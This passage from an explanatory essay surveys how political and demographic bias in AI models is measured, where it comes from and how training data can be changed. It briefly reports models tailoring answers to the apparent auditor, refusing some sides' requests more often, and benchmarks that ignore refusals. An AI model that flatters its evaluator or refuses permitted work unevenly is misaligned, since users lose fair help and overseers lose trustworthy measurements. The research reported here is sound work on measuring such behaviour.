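OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in the ones that do. Edwards (2025) argued in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* that the details of the test don't match the company's talk of objectivity. A chatbot could stop validating its users' political views and still favor one political side.

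Anthropic's test, published a month later, uses pairs of opposing requests, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and an essay against them. A grader checks whether the model helped equally with both. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests* (Stephen's Lighthouse). *Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reports that two Claude models scored 94 and 95 percent for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 percent. The requests concerned American politics, and each conversation consisted of one request and one reply.

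Claude was also the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check with GPT-5 as the grader, in which GPT-5 disagreed with Claude most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. *Clash of Languages* (2026), an independent study that also used paired requests, had the same problem. Google's Gemini graded 14.5 percent of pairs as not even-handed, and an OpenAI model found fewer. The researchers examined 12 of the disagreements and sided with Gemini in 11. They also searched for typical refusal phrases and found 2.86 times as many refusals when the request was to argue against something as when it was to argue for it.

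### What independent raters think

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans, rather than automated graders, rate chatbot answers. They took questions on 20 disputed issues from Reddit, some worded neutrally and some angrily, and gave them to five chatbots. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted approval to a scale from 0 to 1.

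| Answers | Approval from the liberal side | Approval from the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT 5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| GPT 5.4, told to give both sides | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Four of the five models lean liberal. Greater distrust of AI among conservatives is unlikely to explain this, because they liked the two-sided answers about as much as liberals did. The lean is mild, and nothing in these ratings suggests that the models talk like the most extreme people on the internet. GPT 5.4 had the largest gap in its ordinary answers, 0.12, compared with 0.28 when it deliberately argued for the liberal side.

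The averages hide differences between issues. Most of the models pleased conservatives more on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech. Grok's near-perfect balance came partly from leaning liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. Answers to charged questions were less popular than answers to neutral ones, in line with OpenAI's finding about its own models.

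Other independent tests mostly find a lean in the same direction. In a study reported by Harrison (2025), Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors found that both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models, and that instructing the models to be neutral could reduce it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes most leading models as left of center but reports conflicting results for Grok. Some studies also place Grok left of center, while another calls it the only right-leaning model of eight.

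### Why wording changes the result

Some of these conflicts come from the tests. Many studies use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz in which people agree or disagree with a list of statements. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) points out that the list is unbalanced, so a model that tends to agree with the statements will score too far to the right. The study also finds that models adjust their answers to the kind of person who seems to be asking. A researcher who sounds like a liberal academic may therefore measure a lean that other users would not see.

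A different problem is that forced choices can exaggerate a model's bias. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) described conflicts between two countries and asked models which side had acted more justifiably. When Qwen 2.5, a chatbot from the Chinese company Alibaba, had to answer with a single letter, the odds favored China by about 18 to 1. When it could first explain its reasoning in a sentence or two, the odds fell to about 2 to 1, and its final choices were split almost evenly. Few people ask a chatbot to judge a conflict with one letter, so the first figure probably overstates the bias users would notice.

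Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinions models gave when asked and the direction in which they shifted other people's posts. For example, models spoke favorably of atheism when asked but made posts about it less favorable. A developer who tested only direct questions would have missed this.

### Tracing a skew to its source

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is the clearest way to find where a skew comes from. Bladon and Bent did this for seven small models from seven companies. Six of the base models were close to neutral between countries, including Qwen's, which slightly disfavored China. After post-training, six of the seven models shifted in the direction associated with their maker's country or region, although only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China. Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training creates the preference,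 but concede that it might instead bring out one that the base model had already learned and their questions couldn't detect.

Stereotypes follow a different pattern, in that they mostly come from the corpus and seem to survive later training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) used pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, to test a small Olmo 2 model repeatedly during post-training. Between the first and last reported tests, 800 training steps apart, no type of bias changed by as much as 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the earlier finding that post-training made a model's characters more often female but left nurses and mechanics at opposite ends of the ranking.

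The narrow range of opinion comes mainly from post-training, since the matching base models had more variety. The source of the liberal lean is less clear. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every pretraining corpus researchers have checked, but the imbalance was much greater in the example dialogues for Olmo 3, and the older base models were closest to moderates. The corpus may supply a slight lean that post-training then strengthens. Developers can also change a model's lean quickly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) had a simulated, strongly liberal user discuss abortion with two versions of Grok. By the third exchange, the average stance score was 9.2 for the version tested in February 2026 and 3.9 for the one tested in July. Both averages rest on fewer than 30 answers, but neither public opinion on abortion nor the text on the web changes that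 much in five months.

A skew can even come from the instructions a company adds to each request. X has a button that asks Grok to explain a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated it with X's published instructions and tried it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok backed up anti-abortion posts much more often than posts supporting abortion rights, although Stray and colleagues had found that the ordinary answers of a closely related version pleased liberals more on this issue. Tsirtsis and colleagues then removed the instructions one at a time. Without the instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant.

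## What an unbiased model would be

Saying that a model leans left, or that it draws too few women, means comparing it with some standard. Researchers have compared models with opinion polls, labor statistics, an even split and the models' own training data. These standards often differ, so a model that moves closer to one may move further from another. Anyone who wants to remove a model's bias has to choose which standard the model should match.

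### A picture of a company director

Suppose that people ask an image generator for "a picture of a company director". Women appear in 10 percent of the training pictures whose captions mention a director but no gender, and they make up 30 percent of the actual directors in the users' country. Both figures are hypothetical. Four reasonable standards give four different results:

| Standard | What 100 users would get |
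|---|---|
| Match the corpus | 10 women and 90 men |
| Match present reality | 30 women and 70 men |
| Show groups equally | 50 women and 50 men |
| Ask the user | A question about whom to show |

Matching the corpus requires the fewest decisions from the developer, and people often defend it by pointing out that a model returns whatever is common in its data. The programmer Dan Luu responds to this defense in *A discussion of discussions on AI bias*. An Asian student had asked an image tool called Playground AI to turn her photo into a professional LinkedIn portrait, and it gave her a white face with blue eyes. Commenters answered that most stock photos of professionals show white people. Luu compares this to a garage whose software books an oil change when a customer requests winter tires because oil changes are more common, which explains the mistake but doesn't excuse it.

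The comparison works well for the student, because her photo already showed what she looked like, but less well for the company director, because the request doesn't specify a gender and the generator has to supply one.

Developers who want a model to match reality must decide which population it should reflect. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) mentions the option of making results for "CEO" searches follow the demographic proportions where the searcher lives. A generator that did this for users in a hundred countries would need a hundred figures for gender alone.

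Showing groups equally requires a list of groups. If the list has ten ethnic groups, a group that makes up 1 percent of the population would be 10 percent of the directors shown. Applying this standard regardless of context also produces falsehoods, such as the racially diverse Nazi soldiers that Google's Gemini drew in 2024.

Asking the user avoids guesswork, but few people want to answer questions about gender, age and ethnicity before they get a picture. If nine in ten of those who answer choose a man, the pictures will be as skewed as the training data.

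A picture of one person can't be 30 percent female, so standards based on proportions only make sense over many requests. Software that always picks the most likely result would draw 100 men in 100 requests under either of the first two standards.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models. More than half measured associations, such as which jobs a model gives to men and women, without specifying whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it ought to be. Thirty-two of the 37 rewarded models for treating all groups identically, but identical treatment gives the wrong answer to some questions. For example, the US military draft has applied only to men, and a synagogue may legally consider only Jewish candidates for some leadership jobs.

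Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions, half of which call for treating groups differently. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used some of them to test ten models. The models usually did better when a prompt made them decide whether group differences mattered before answering, and this method got the best score in 28 of 40 comparisons. The score covers only the questions for which the test's makers wanted different treatment, and some of those are political. One question is whether there should be an effort to raise the share of Black or white Americans among college teachers. Zhang and colleagues count "neither" as a mistake, though an opponent of affirmative action would count it as correct. Wang and colleagues accept that such questions depend on values and advise people to pick the tests that fit their own values.

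### A contested political question

Suppose that 60 percent of a country's people want a higher minimum wage, and a user asks a chatbot whether the government should raise it. The same kind of choice arises:

- To match public opinion, the chatbot would say yes to 60 users in every 100 and no to the other 40.
- To weigh the evidence, it would summarize what studies have found about pay and jobs, and give the conclusion they best support.
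- To present several views, it would explain why a union, a café owner and an economist might disagree.
- To decline, it would reply that it doesn't take sides on political questions.

Public opinion can be mistaken about facts. A user who gets a "no" also can't tell that the chatbot picked it more or less at random. Evidence can show how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates, but not how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for better pay. If the evidence happens to support one party's factual claims, an accurate chatbot will also seem to lean toward that party.

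Presenting several views requires a cut-off for which views to include, since a geography answer shouldn't have to make a case for a flat Earth. In the study by Stray and colleagues, liberal and conservative Americans liked two-sided answers about equally. This is a practical point in the standard's favor, although both sides can approve of an answer that is wrong.

Declining a request leaves the user without help, even if it seems the safest option, and a model may refuse some people's requests more often than others'. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth, 2026) cites research that found refusal rates differed across genders, nationalities and religions. The paper adds that many tests discard refusals as missing data, so a developer could appear to reduce bias by making a model refuse more.

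Some researchers want models to reflect disagreement rather than favor one view, an approach called *pluralistic alignment*. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three forms of it. An Overton pluralistic model covers the range of reasonable answers in a single reply. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.) A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective, such as a libertarian or Catholic one, when a user requests it. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

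Each form still requires the developer to decide which answers are reasonable or which population counts. Steering also works only if the model can express a perspective without exaggerating it, and post-trained models often exaggerate. Sorensen and colleagues warned that ordinary post-training might make a model's answers less like the spread of opinion in a population, and Grief-Albert and colleagues later found that it did. Pluralism is still an improvement for questions on which reasonable people disagree, because users at least learn that the disagreement exists.

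### Accuracy, harm and neutrality

These standards reflect different ideas of what bias is. Rudolph and colleagues start from the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition, "a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness". If the norm is accuracy, a model is biased when it implies that 10 percent of directors are women and the true figure is 30 percent, which anyone can check by counting.

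However, Rudolph and colleagues argue that acting on an accurate generalization can also be biased. Suppose older people in the United States are worse with computers, but those in Europe are not. A manager who assumes that an older colleague needs help will be wrong if that colleague has just moved from Europe. Or suppose a coach leaves a woman out of a basketball team because women are shorter on average. The generalization is true and unlikely to change, but most people would still call the decision unfair.

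Someone who thinks bias is inaccuracy could reply, much as Resnik did about bank loans, that the coach ignored how well she plays, which is better evidence. But that reply doesn't work when the coach has only a list of names, which is closer to the position of a model that has to fill in a detail the user left out.

Another view ties bias to harm. In a 2020 survey of research on language technology, Blodgett and colleagues complained that papers about bias often failed to explain what was harmful, to whom and why. They wanted researchers to start from existing social hierarchies and focus on behavior that keeps disadvantaged groups down. On this view, the same error can be more serious when it is about one group than another. One of Wang and colleagues' questions describes a man with a briefcase and a man in a wheelchair at a lawyer's office, and someone assumes that one of them couldn't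 follow the discussion. In the test, that assumption counts as more harmful if it is about the man in the wheelchair, because it matches a stereotype.

The focus on harm explains why people object to a model that links nurses with women but not to one that links nurses with blue uniforms. But people disagree about who is worse off, and the answer can change between countries or subjects. Anyone who thinks fairness means identical treatment will also consider a standard that varies with harm unfair in itself.

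Rudolph and colleagues doubt that being unbiased can be separated from context and norms. If they are right, no model can be unbiased by every standard, and a better corpus would not change that. But some outputs are bad by almost any standard. Playground AI's portrait of the student misrepresented her, was a worse result than a white user would have got, and wasn't what she had asked for. Developers can fix failures like this without first settling what proportion of company directors should be women.

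### When measures of fairness conflict

Two standards can also conflict for mathematical reasons, even if everyone agrees about the facts. The best-known case concerns COMPAS, software that scores American criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a high-risk label. The software's maker replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both statements could be true, and that the label's equal reliability helps to explain the disparity ProPublica found.

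Her proof uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders who do not get the label.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but get the label anyway.

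In a group of N people, *p*N reoffend, and the software correctly labels (1 − FNR) × *p*N of them. These correct labels are a fraction PPV of all the labels, so for each one there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of people with a wrong label. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

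Suppose the software works equally well for two groups in the sense that, in both, 80% of the people it flags as likely to reoffend do so (PPV), and it misses 20% of those who reoffend (FNR). Half of group A reoffend, compared with a fifth of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labeled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly labeled high risk | 100 | 40 |
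| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, and the software labels the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the label in group A as in group B. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5 percent, the software could wrongly label only 25 of its members. If it still labeled 400 of group A's reoffenders, the label would be 94 percent reliable in group A and 80 percent reliable in group B, so a judge would have reason to treat the same label differently in each group. If the label stayed 80 percent reliable in group A, the software could label only 100 of that group's 500 reoffenders.

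In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If a model had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, this difference alone would make its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They wanted a score of 70 percent to mean a 70 percent chance of reoffending in each group. They also wanted the average score among reoffenders to be the same in both groups, and the average among people who do not reoffend to be the same in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if the two groups have the same base rate or the software predicts perfectly, and they can nearly hold only if one of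 those two cases is nearly true. For a yes-or-no label, the conflict also disappears if nobody is wrongly given the label, since the false positive rate is then zero in both groups.

These proofs apply to any way of producing scores, including a panel of unprejudiced judges. They support the claim that scores will nearly always be biased by some measure, but they do not show that skewed training data causes that bias or that any single measure is impossible to satisfy. A court could decide that wrongly labeling people high risk is the worst error, require equal false positive rates, and accept that the scores may fail other measures.

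The base rates may reflect discrimination. Researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests, so if the police watch one group more closely, its members will seem to reoffend more often even if they behave no differently. A perfect prediction of arrests would then satisfy all of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions while reproducing the police's bias.

### Whether these measures apply to a chatbot

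Anthis and colleagues argue that fairness measures designed for risk software, which has one task and a known population, do not carry over to general-purpose language models. A false positive rate, for example, requires a set of people, a prediction about each and a true outcome. A corpus is not a list of people, and one model might edit emails in Canada and screen loan applicants in Kenya. Anthis and colleagues also cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair across every population someone might apply it to.

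They also argue that gender, nationality and religion can't be removed from a large body of text the way a lender can delete a "gender" column from a spreadsheet. Their example is a sentence saying that Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Without "Portugal", the reader loses the hint that she went to Brazil and spoke the language. Removing information about gender from a model might make its lending decisions fairer, but would damage its medical advice, where pregnancy matters. Two models that are each fair can also form an unfair system when one uses the other's output.

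They conclude that general fairness is impossible for a language model. But they acknowledge that they have not proved this mathematically, that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problem, and that nobody has worked out how far a model could satisfy the existing ones.

Vladimirova and colleagues reply that if fairness depends on context, people have even more need of comparable evidence about each context. To show how much a verdict can vary, they tested one small model, Qwen 2.5, on prompts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, and counted how often its output contained stereotyped words. The rate for whichever group fared worst was 23 percent when the model continued a story and 4 percent when it wrote a personnel memo. An auditor who allowed up to 5 percent would have failed the model on the story and passed it on the memo. They therefore want every claim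 about fairness to come with a standard record of the prompts, settings and scoring behind it.

Their experiment fits Anthis and colleagues' view that a model has no single level of fairness, but it also suggests that a narrower claim, such as one about how the model writes personnel memos, can be tested. The lending example is also weaker than it looks, because it assumes that developers have to remove gender from the model itself. A bank could leave gender out of the applications it submits and check whether changing the applicant's name changes the decision, while a doctor could still use the same model to ask about pregnancy. A model may still be fair in a particular use, even though no model can be fair in every use.

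### Targets that governments have chosen

In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models the federal government buys to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user requests those judgments or can readily see them.

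The word "intentionally" could make doing nothing about the corpus the safest way to comply with the neutrality rule. A political lean that a model absorbs from its corpus is not intentional, while a decision to show more female directors than the corpus does might be. The order also lists diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma, as Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. Critics see a neutrality rule that singles out one side's ideas as partisan. Its supporters can answer that most tests find that models lean left, so that is the lean to correct.

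The budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies how to apply the order in a December 2025 memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and new contracts must include both principles. They must collect basic documentation about each model and may request more, such as results from tests that use pairs of political prompts. They can end a contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. The memo does not define a passing score, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

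Agencies have since taken different approaches. On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon issued contract templates based on both principles and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory, Harper reports. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, loosened its requirements. Its earlier draft required models to be "truthful, neutral, and nonpartisan", as summarized by Alston Privacy, a law firm's site. Technology companies objected, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The version that took effect on October 19 mostly drops the neutrality language, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports. Sellers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test a model for bias and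 for "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is more concerned with discrimination than with political neutrality. Article 10 covers the data used to develop high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and education. Providers must examine this data for biases that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must also be representative enough for the system's purpose, including the people and places it is meant for. Under strict conditions, providers may process sensitive information such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, because comparing groups is hard without knowing who belongs to them.

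Because these rules concern a particular use, they avoid much of Anthis and colleagues' objection. But they do not specify a measure of fairness, so a provider whose system behaved like the risk software above would still have to decide which kind of error to equalize. Under the act's original timetable, the rules would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

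A company that sells in both markets may have to explain one government's target to the other. Vought's memo lets American agencies ask for details of any changes a developer made to a model to comply with foreign regulations.

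## Changing the training data

The EU's rules for high-risk systems assume that a provider can make its training data more representative. Developers can try this in several ways before or during pretraining. The easiest is to leave the text as it is and change how much each piece counts in training.

### Making some posts count less

In the hypothetical town that argued over a new road, people with strong views wrote 16 times as much per person as people with mild ones. Counting each strong post one-sixteenth as much as a mild one would restore the town's shares of 20 and 80 percent, because the 160 strong posts would count as 10 and the 40 mild ones as 40. A developer could do this by showing the model each mild post 16 times as often as each strong one.

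The correction reduces the effective size of the corpus. Survey researchers estimate the effective size of a weighted sample by squaring the total weight and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 50² divided by 40.6, so the 200 posts are equivalent to about 62 equally weighted ones.

We can calculate these weights only because we invented the town. A developer with a real corpus would have to guess the writers' views from the text.

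In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019) reweighted data from 6 million Twitter users in 2,041 American counties. They used software to estimate each user's age, gender, income and education from their tweets. They then gave more weight to users from groups that were scarcer in the Twitter sample than in the county's census figures, and used the weighted tweets to predict health statistics such as deaths from heart disease. Standard survey weights didn't improve the predictions and often made them worse. Some groups had very few users in a county, and the software's estimates varied less than users' real characteristics. Its income estimates had a correlation of only 0.41 with the incomes people reported. After the researchers adjusted for these problems, predictions were on average 17.8 percent more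 accurate than without weights.

Reweighting can therefore help, but age and income are poor substitutes for opinion. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* tested weights on more than 30,000 interviews with people who had chosen to join online survey panels. Across 24 questions with known answers, the average error was 8.4 percentage points without weights and at least 6 points with them. The information used for weighting mattered more than the statistical method. On questions about political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points without weights. Weighting by demographics reduced it by only 2.9 points, while adding political facts such as party and voter registration brought it down to 10.6. Pew could get these facts by asking its respondents, which a developer can't do with the people who wrote three billion web documents.

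Even perfect knowledge of the people who wrote wouldn't show what the others think. Only 40 of the town's 800 mild residents wrote anything, and the weighting assumes they are typical of the other 760. If most of the 40 are retired people with time to write, the weighted corpus will contain the right share of mild posts, but the reasons in them will mostly be those of retired people. If nobody under 25 wrote, weighting can't add their views because there are no posts to weight.

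Reweighting works better when the text itself shows which group it belongs to, as with languages. *XDoGE* (2025) describes a method that calculates a weight for each language and repeats text in small languages until they reach their share. This may teach a model more of the language, but it doesn't add text from more speakers. If most of the available text is scripture and government notices, the model will train on those more often.

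Developers can also find out who rated their data. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) copied ratings from underrepresented groups of raters until each group's share of the ratings matched its share of the population. In their simulations of hate speech detection, an unrepresentative group of raters hardly affected a model's accuracy but made its probabilities less reliable. Copying the ratings corrected this. The technique could improve toxicity filters, which learn from such ratings and have a history of mistakes about minorities.

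### What toxicity filters remove

Two studies from 2021 showed that attempts to make models less toxic could harm minorities. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods applied to GPT-2 after pretraining. These methods didn't change the corpus, but they relied on the same kind of toxicity ratings as filters. The study measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

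Xu and colleagues trace this to the ratings. People who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments name the minorities they attack. A program that learns from these ratings treats the dialect and the groups' names as signs of toxicity.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, scored C4's documents with the Perspective toxicity tool and trained models on what remained after each of three increasingly strict filters. The strictest filter kept only 22 percent of the documents. The researchers then had each model continue each harmless prompt 25 times. Without the extra filtering, 44 percent of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. The loosest filter reduced this to 28 percent and the strictest to 17 percent.

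The filtered models became worse at predicting text, especially tweets in African American English and text about minorities. The original model had predicted text about actresses and actors almost equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about actresses than on text about actors. Perspective's scores also became less reliable as the models became less toxic. Of the strictest model's outputs that Perspective rated as probably toxic, 30 percent contained the word "gay". When people checked the highest-scoring outputs of heavily detoxified models, they judged most of them harmless.

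The strictest filter was extreme, since Perspective scored only about 0.6 percent of C4's documents as more likely toxic than not. Removing only those documents would probably do much less damage, but it might also achieve less.

### Whether removing insults removes stereotypes

Toxic text and stereotyped text overlap, but they aren't the same. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested whether removing one reduces the other. They trained small models on about 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Each model took about 30 hours of graphics processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a standard older model, so they could train a new one from scratch for every experiment.

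Automatic classifiers marked 3.4 percent of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful. When the researchers removed these sentences, the model was less likely to prefer a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, but its language ability was slightly worse. They then removed the same number of harmless sentences from a fresh copy of the corpus. Language ability fell by about as much, but bias fell less, so the model had learned some of its stereotypes from the toxic sentences.

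This is fairly direct evidence that filtering can reduce bias, but it comes only from small models that fill in missing words and don't hold conversations. Trhlik and colleagues also acknowledge that results on such tests correlate only weakly with how models treat people in practical tasks, and that larger models still need testing.

A filter can also target stereotypes directly. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) describes one that finds sentences mentioning a social group, scores how strongly each expresses a stereotype, and removes those above a threshold. It could catch a sentence such as "Women can't do math". But "The nurse put down her bag" expresses no stereotype on its own, so the filter has no basis for removing it. The link between nurses and women comes from the proportion of female to male nurses across thousands of such sentences.

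### The case for keeping toxic text

Some researchers doubt that developers should remove toxic text at all. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of a small Olmo model on the same text from C4 and added different amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making each version less toxic. One was *activation steering*, which finds a pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the numbers away from it as the model writes. The table gives average toxicity on one of their two tests, from 0 to 100:

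| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic before any correction, but every correction worked better on it than on the cleaner model. Strong steering made it noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, but with weak steering it was less toxic and better at prediction than the cleaner model was with strong steering.

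Li and colleagues think that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity with internal numbers that it also uses for unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity damages its representation of those ideas too. They think more toxic examples let the model separate them. In support, they found that simple classifiers recognized toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal numbers of a model trained with 4chan data than from those of the model trained on cleaner data.

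The experiment doesn't show that ordinary corpora need more abusive text. The benefit was greatest at around 10 percent 4chan text, far above the share of extremist or hateful documents in the original Dolma. The experiment also measured offensive language, not stereotypes or unfair decisions. Its results are consistent with those of Trhlik and colleagues, because both studies found that toxic text made a model worse before any correction. Any disagreement is about whether developers should judge the corpus by that uncorrected model or by the one people eventually use.

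*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) offers some evidence that a model doesn't need to know a subject well to learn how to behave when it comes up. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of pretraining and could still train the models to respond appropriately to medical requests. Filtering individual tokens worked better than discarding whole documents, because the models lost less of their other knowledge. A similar filter might remove a slur and leave the rest of a page intact, but the study didn't test hateful text, and its results may not apply there.

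### Removing hateful text or explaining it

Nikolaev and Mattheis, who searched Dolma for extremism, leave open whether developers should remove extremist text or keep it and add an explanation. The argument for removal is that models can memorize even rare passages and repeat them to users, including children. Mentioning an extremist idea without criticism may also make it seem normal. Later training can suppress such material without erasing it, so it may reappear in the model's output. This risk is greatest when a company publishes a model for anyone to download and retrain.

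But a filter for extremism also catches writing that opposes it. One of the documents Mattheis read argued against extremism. Stranisci and colleagues had two students assess sentences, and one of the most common reasons to keep a sentence was that it expressed a political viewpoint. One example accused the Democratic Party of letting in foreigners to win votes, and an annotator worried that removing it would lose "some political points of view". The students also wanted to keep some sentences because they were first-person testimony. A victim describing racist abuse may have to quote it, and a crude filter will delete the account along with the abuse.

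Labeling documents instead of filtering them out is a possible compromise. Li and colleagues tested putting a sentence before each training document that states whether it is toxic, then asking the model for a non-toxic document. This reduced toxicity from 41 to 19 on one test, but only from 31 to 30 on the other. The labels come from the same kind of classifier as the filters, so a harmless post in African American English might be labeled toxic. That would still be better than removing the post, because the model could learn the dialect from it.

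### Swapping the groups

Rewriting the training data can fix a stereotype that consists of skewed proportions, which filtering can't. In *counterfactual augmentation*, a program copies every sentence that contains a gendered word and swaps the gender in the copy. Suppose a corpus has 70 sentences that call a nurse "she" and 30 that say "he". The copies add 70 with "he" and 30 with "she", which makes 100 of each. A model that matches the new corpus exactly will give each pronoun a probability of 50 percent.

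Trhlik and colleagues did this to their whole corpus, which made it about 59 percent larger. The model trained on it was clearly less biased. It learned some aspects of language more slowly but nearly caught up with longer training. Duplicating random sentences instead reduced bias only slightly, so the benefit came mainly from the balance rather than the extra text.

The method can produce nonsensical or false sentences when a difference between groups is real. "She gave birth in March" becomes "He gave birth in March", which is usually nonsense. "Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971" becomes "Swiss men could not vote in national elections until 1971", which is false. The corpus now contains both versions, so it provides equal evidence for each. A model trained on it could associate engineers with men less strongly, but also be less accurate about discrimination against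 women.

A developer could exempt sentences about biology, law and history, but would then have to decide which other differences to preserve. Developers face the same choice between present reality and equal treatment when a model draws company directors. Ethnicity and religion also lack neat word pairs like "he" and "she". If a program replaced "Jewish" with "Christian" in a story about a family celebrating Hanukkah, the rest of the story would no longer fit.

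A more flexible method, *perturbation augmentation*, uses a language model to rewrite text, randomly changing references to race as well as gender. In Trhlik and colleagues' experiments, this reduced bias more than simple swapping did and slightly improved language ability. They suggest that the rewritten sentences were more varied. But a language model can also introduce false statements about history, and these tests probably would not have detected them.

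Neither method does much to reduce opinion skew. A program can change a male nurse in a text to a female one by editing a few words, but it can't turn an angry post about a road into what a mild neighbor would have written.

### Recruiting people who stay silent

A developer who wants to know what people with mild opinions think has to ask them. An experiment with employer reviews suggests that asking can change the results a lot. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* (Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, 2018) studied 188,623 reviews on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers from one to five stars. Some reviewers had volunteered, while others wrote because the site shows new visitors only three items before they have to contribute something of their own to see more.

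After adjusting for differences between the two groups of reviewers, the researchers found that volunteers were 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five. These gaps were small but changed which industries looked better to work in. Volunteers rated advertising and marketing above consulting, while people who had to contribute ranked them in reverse.

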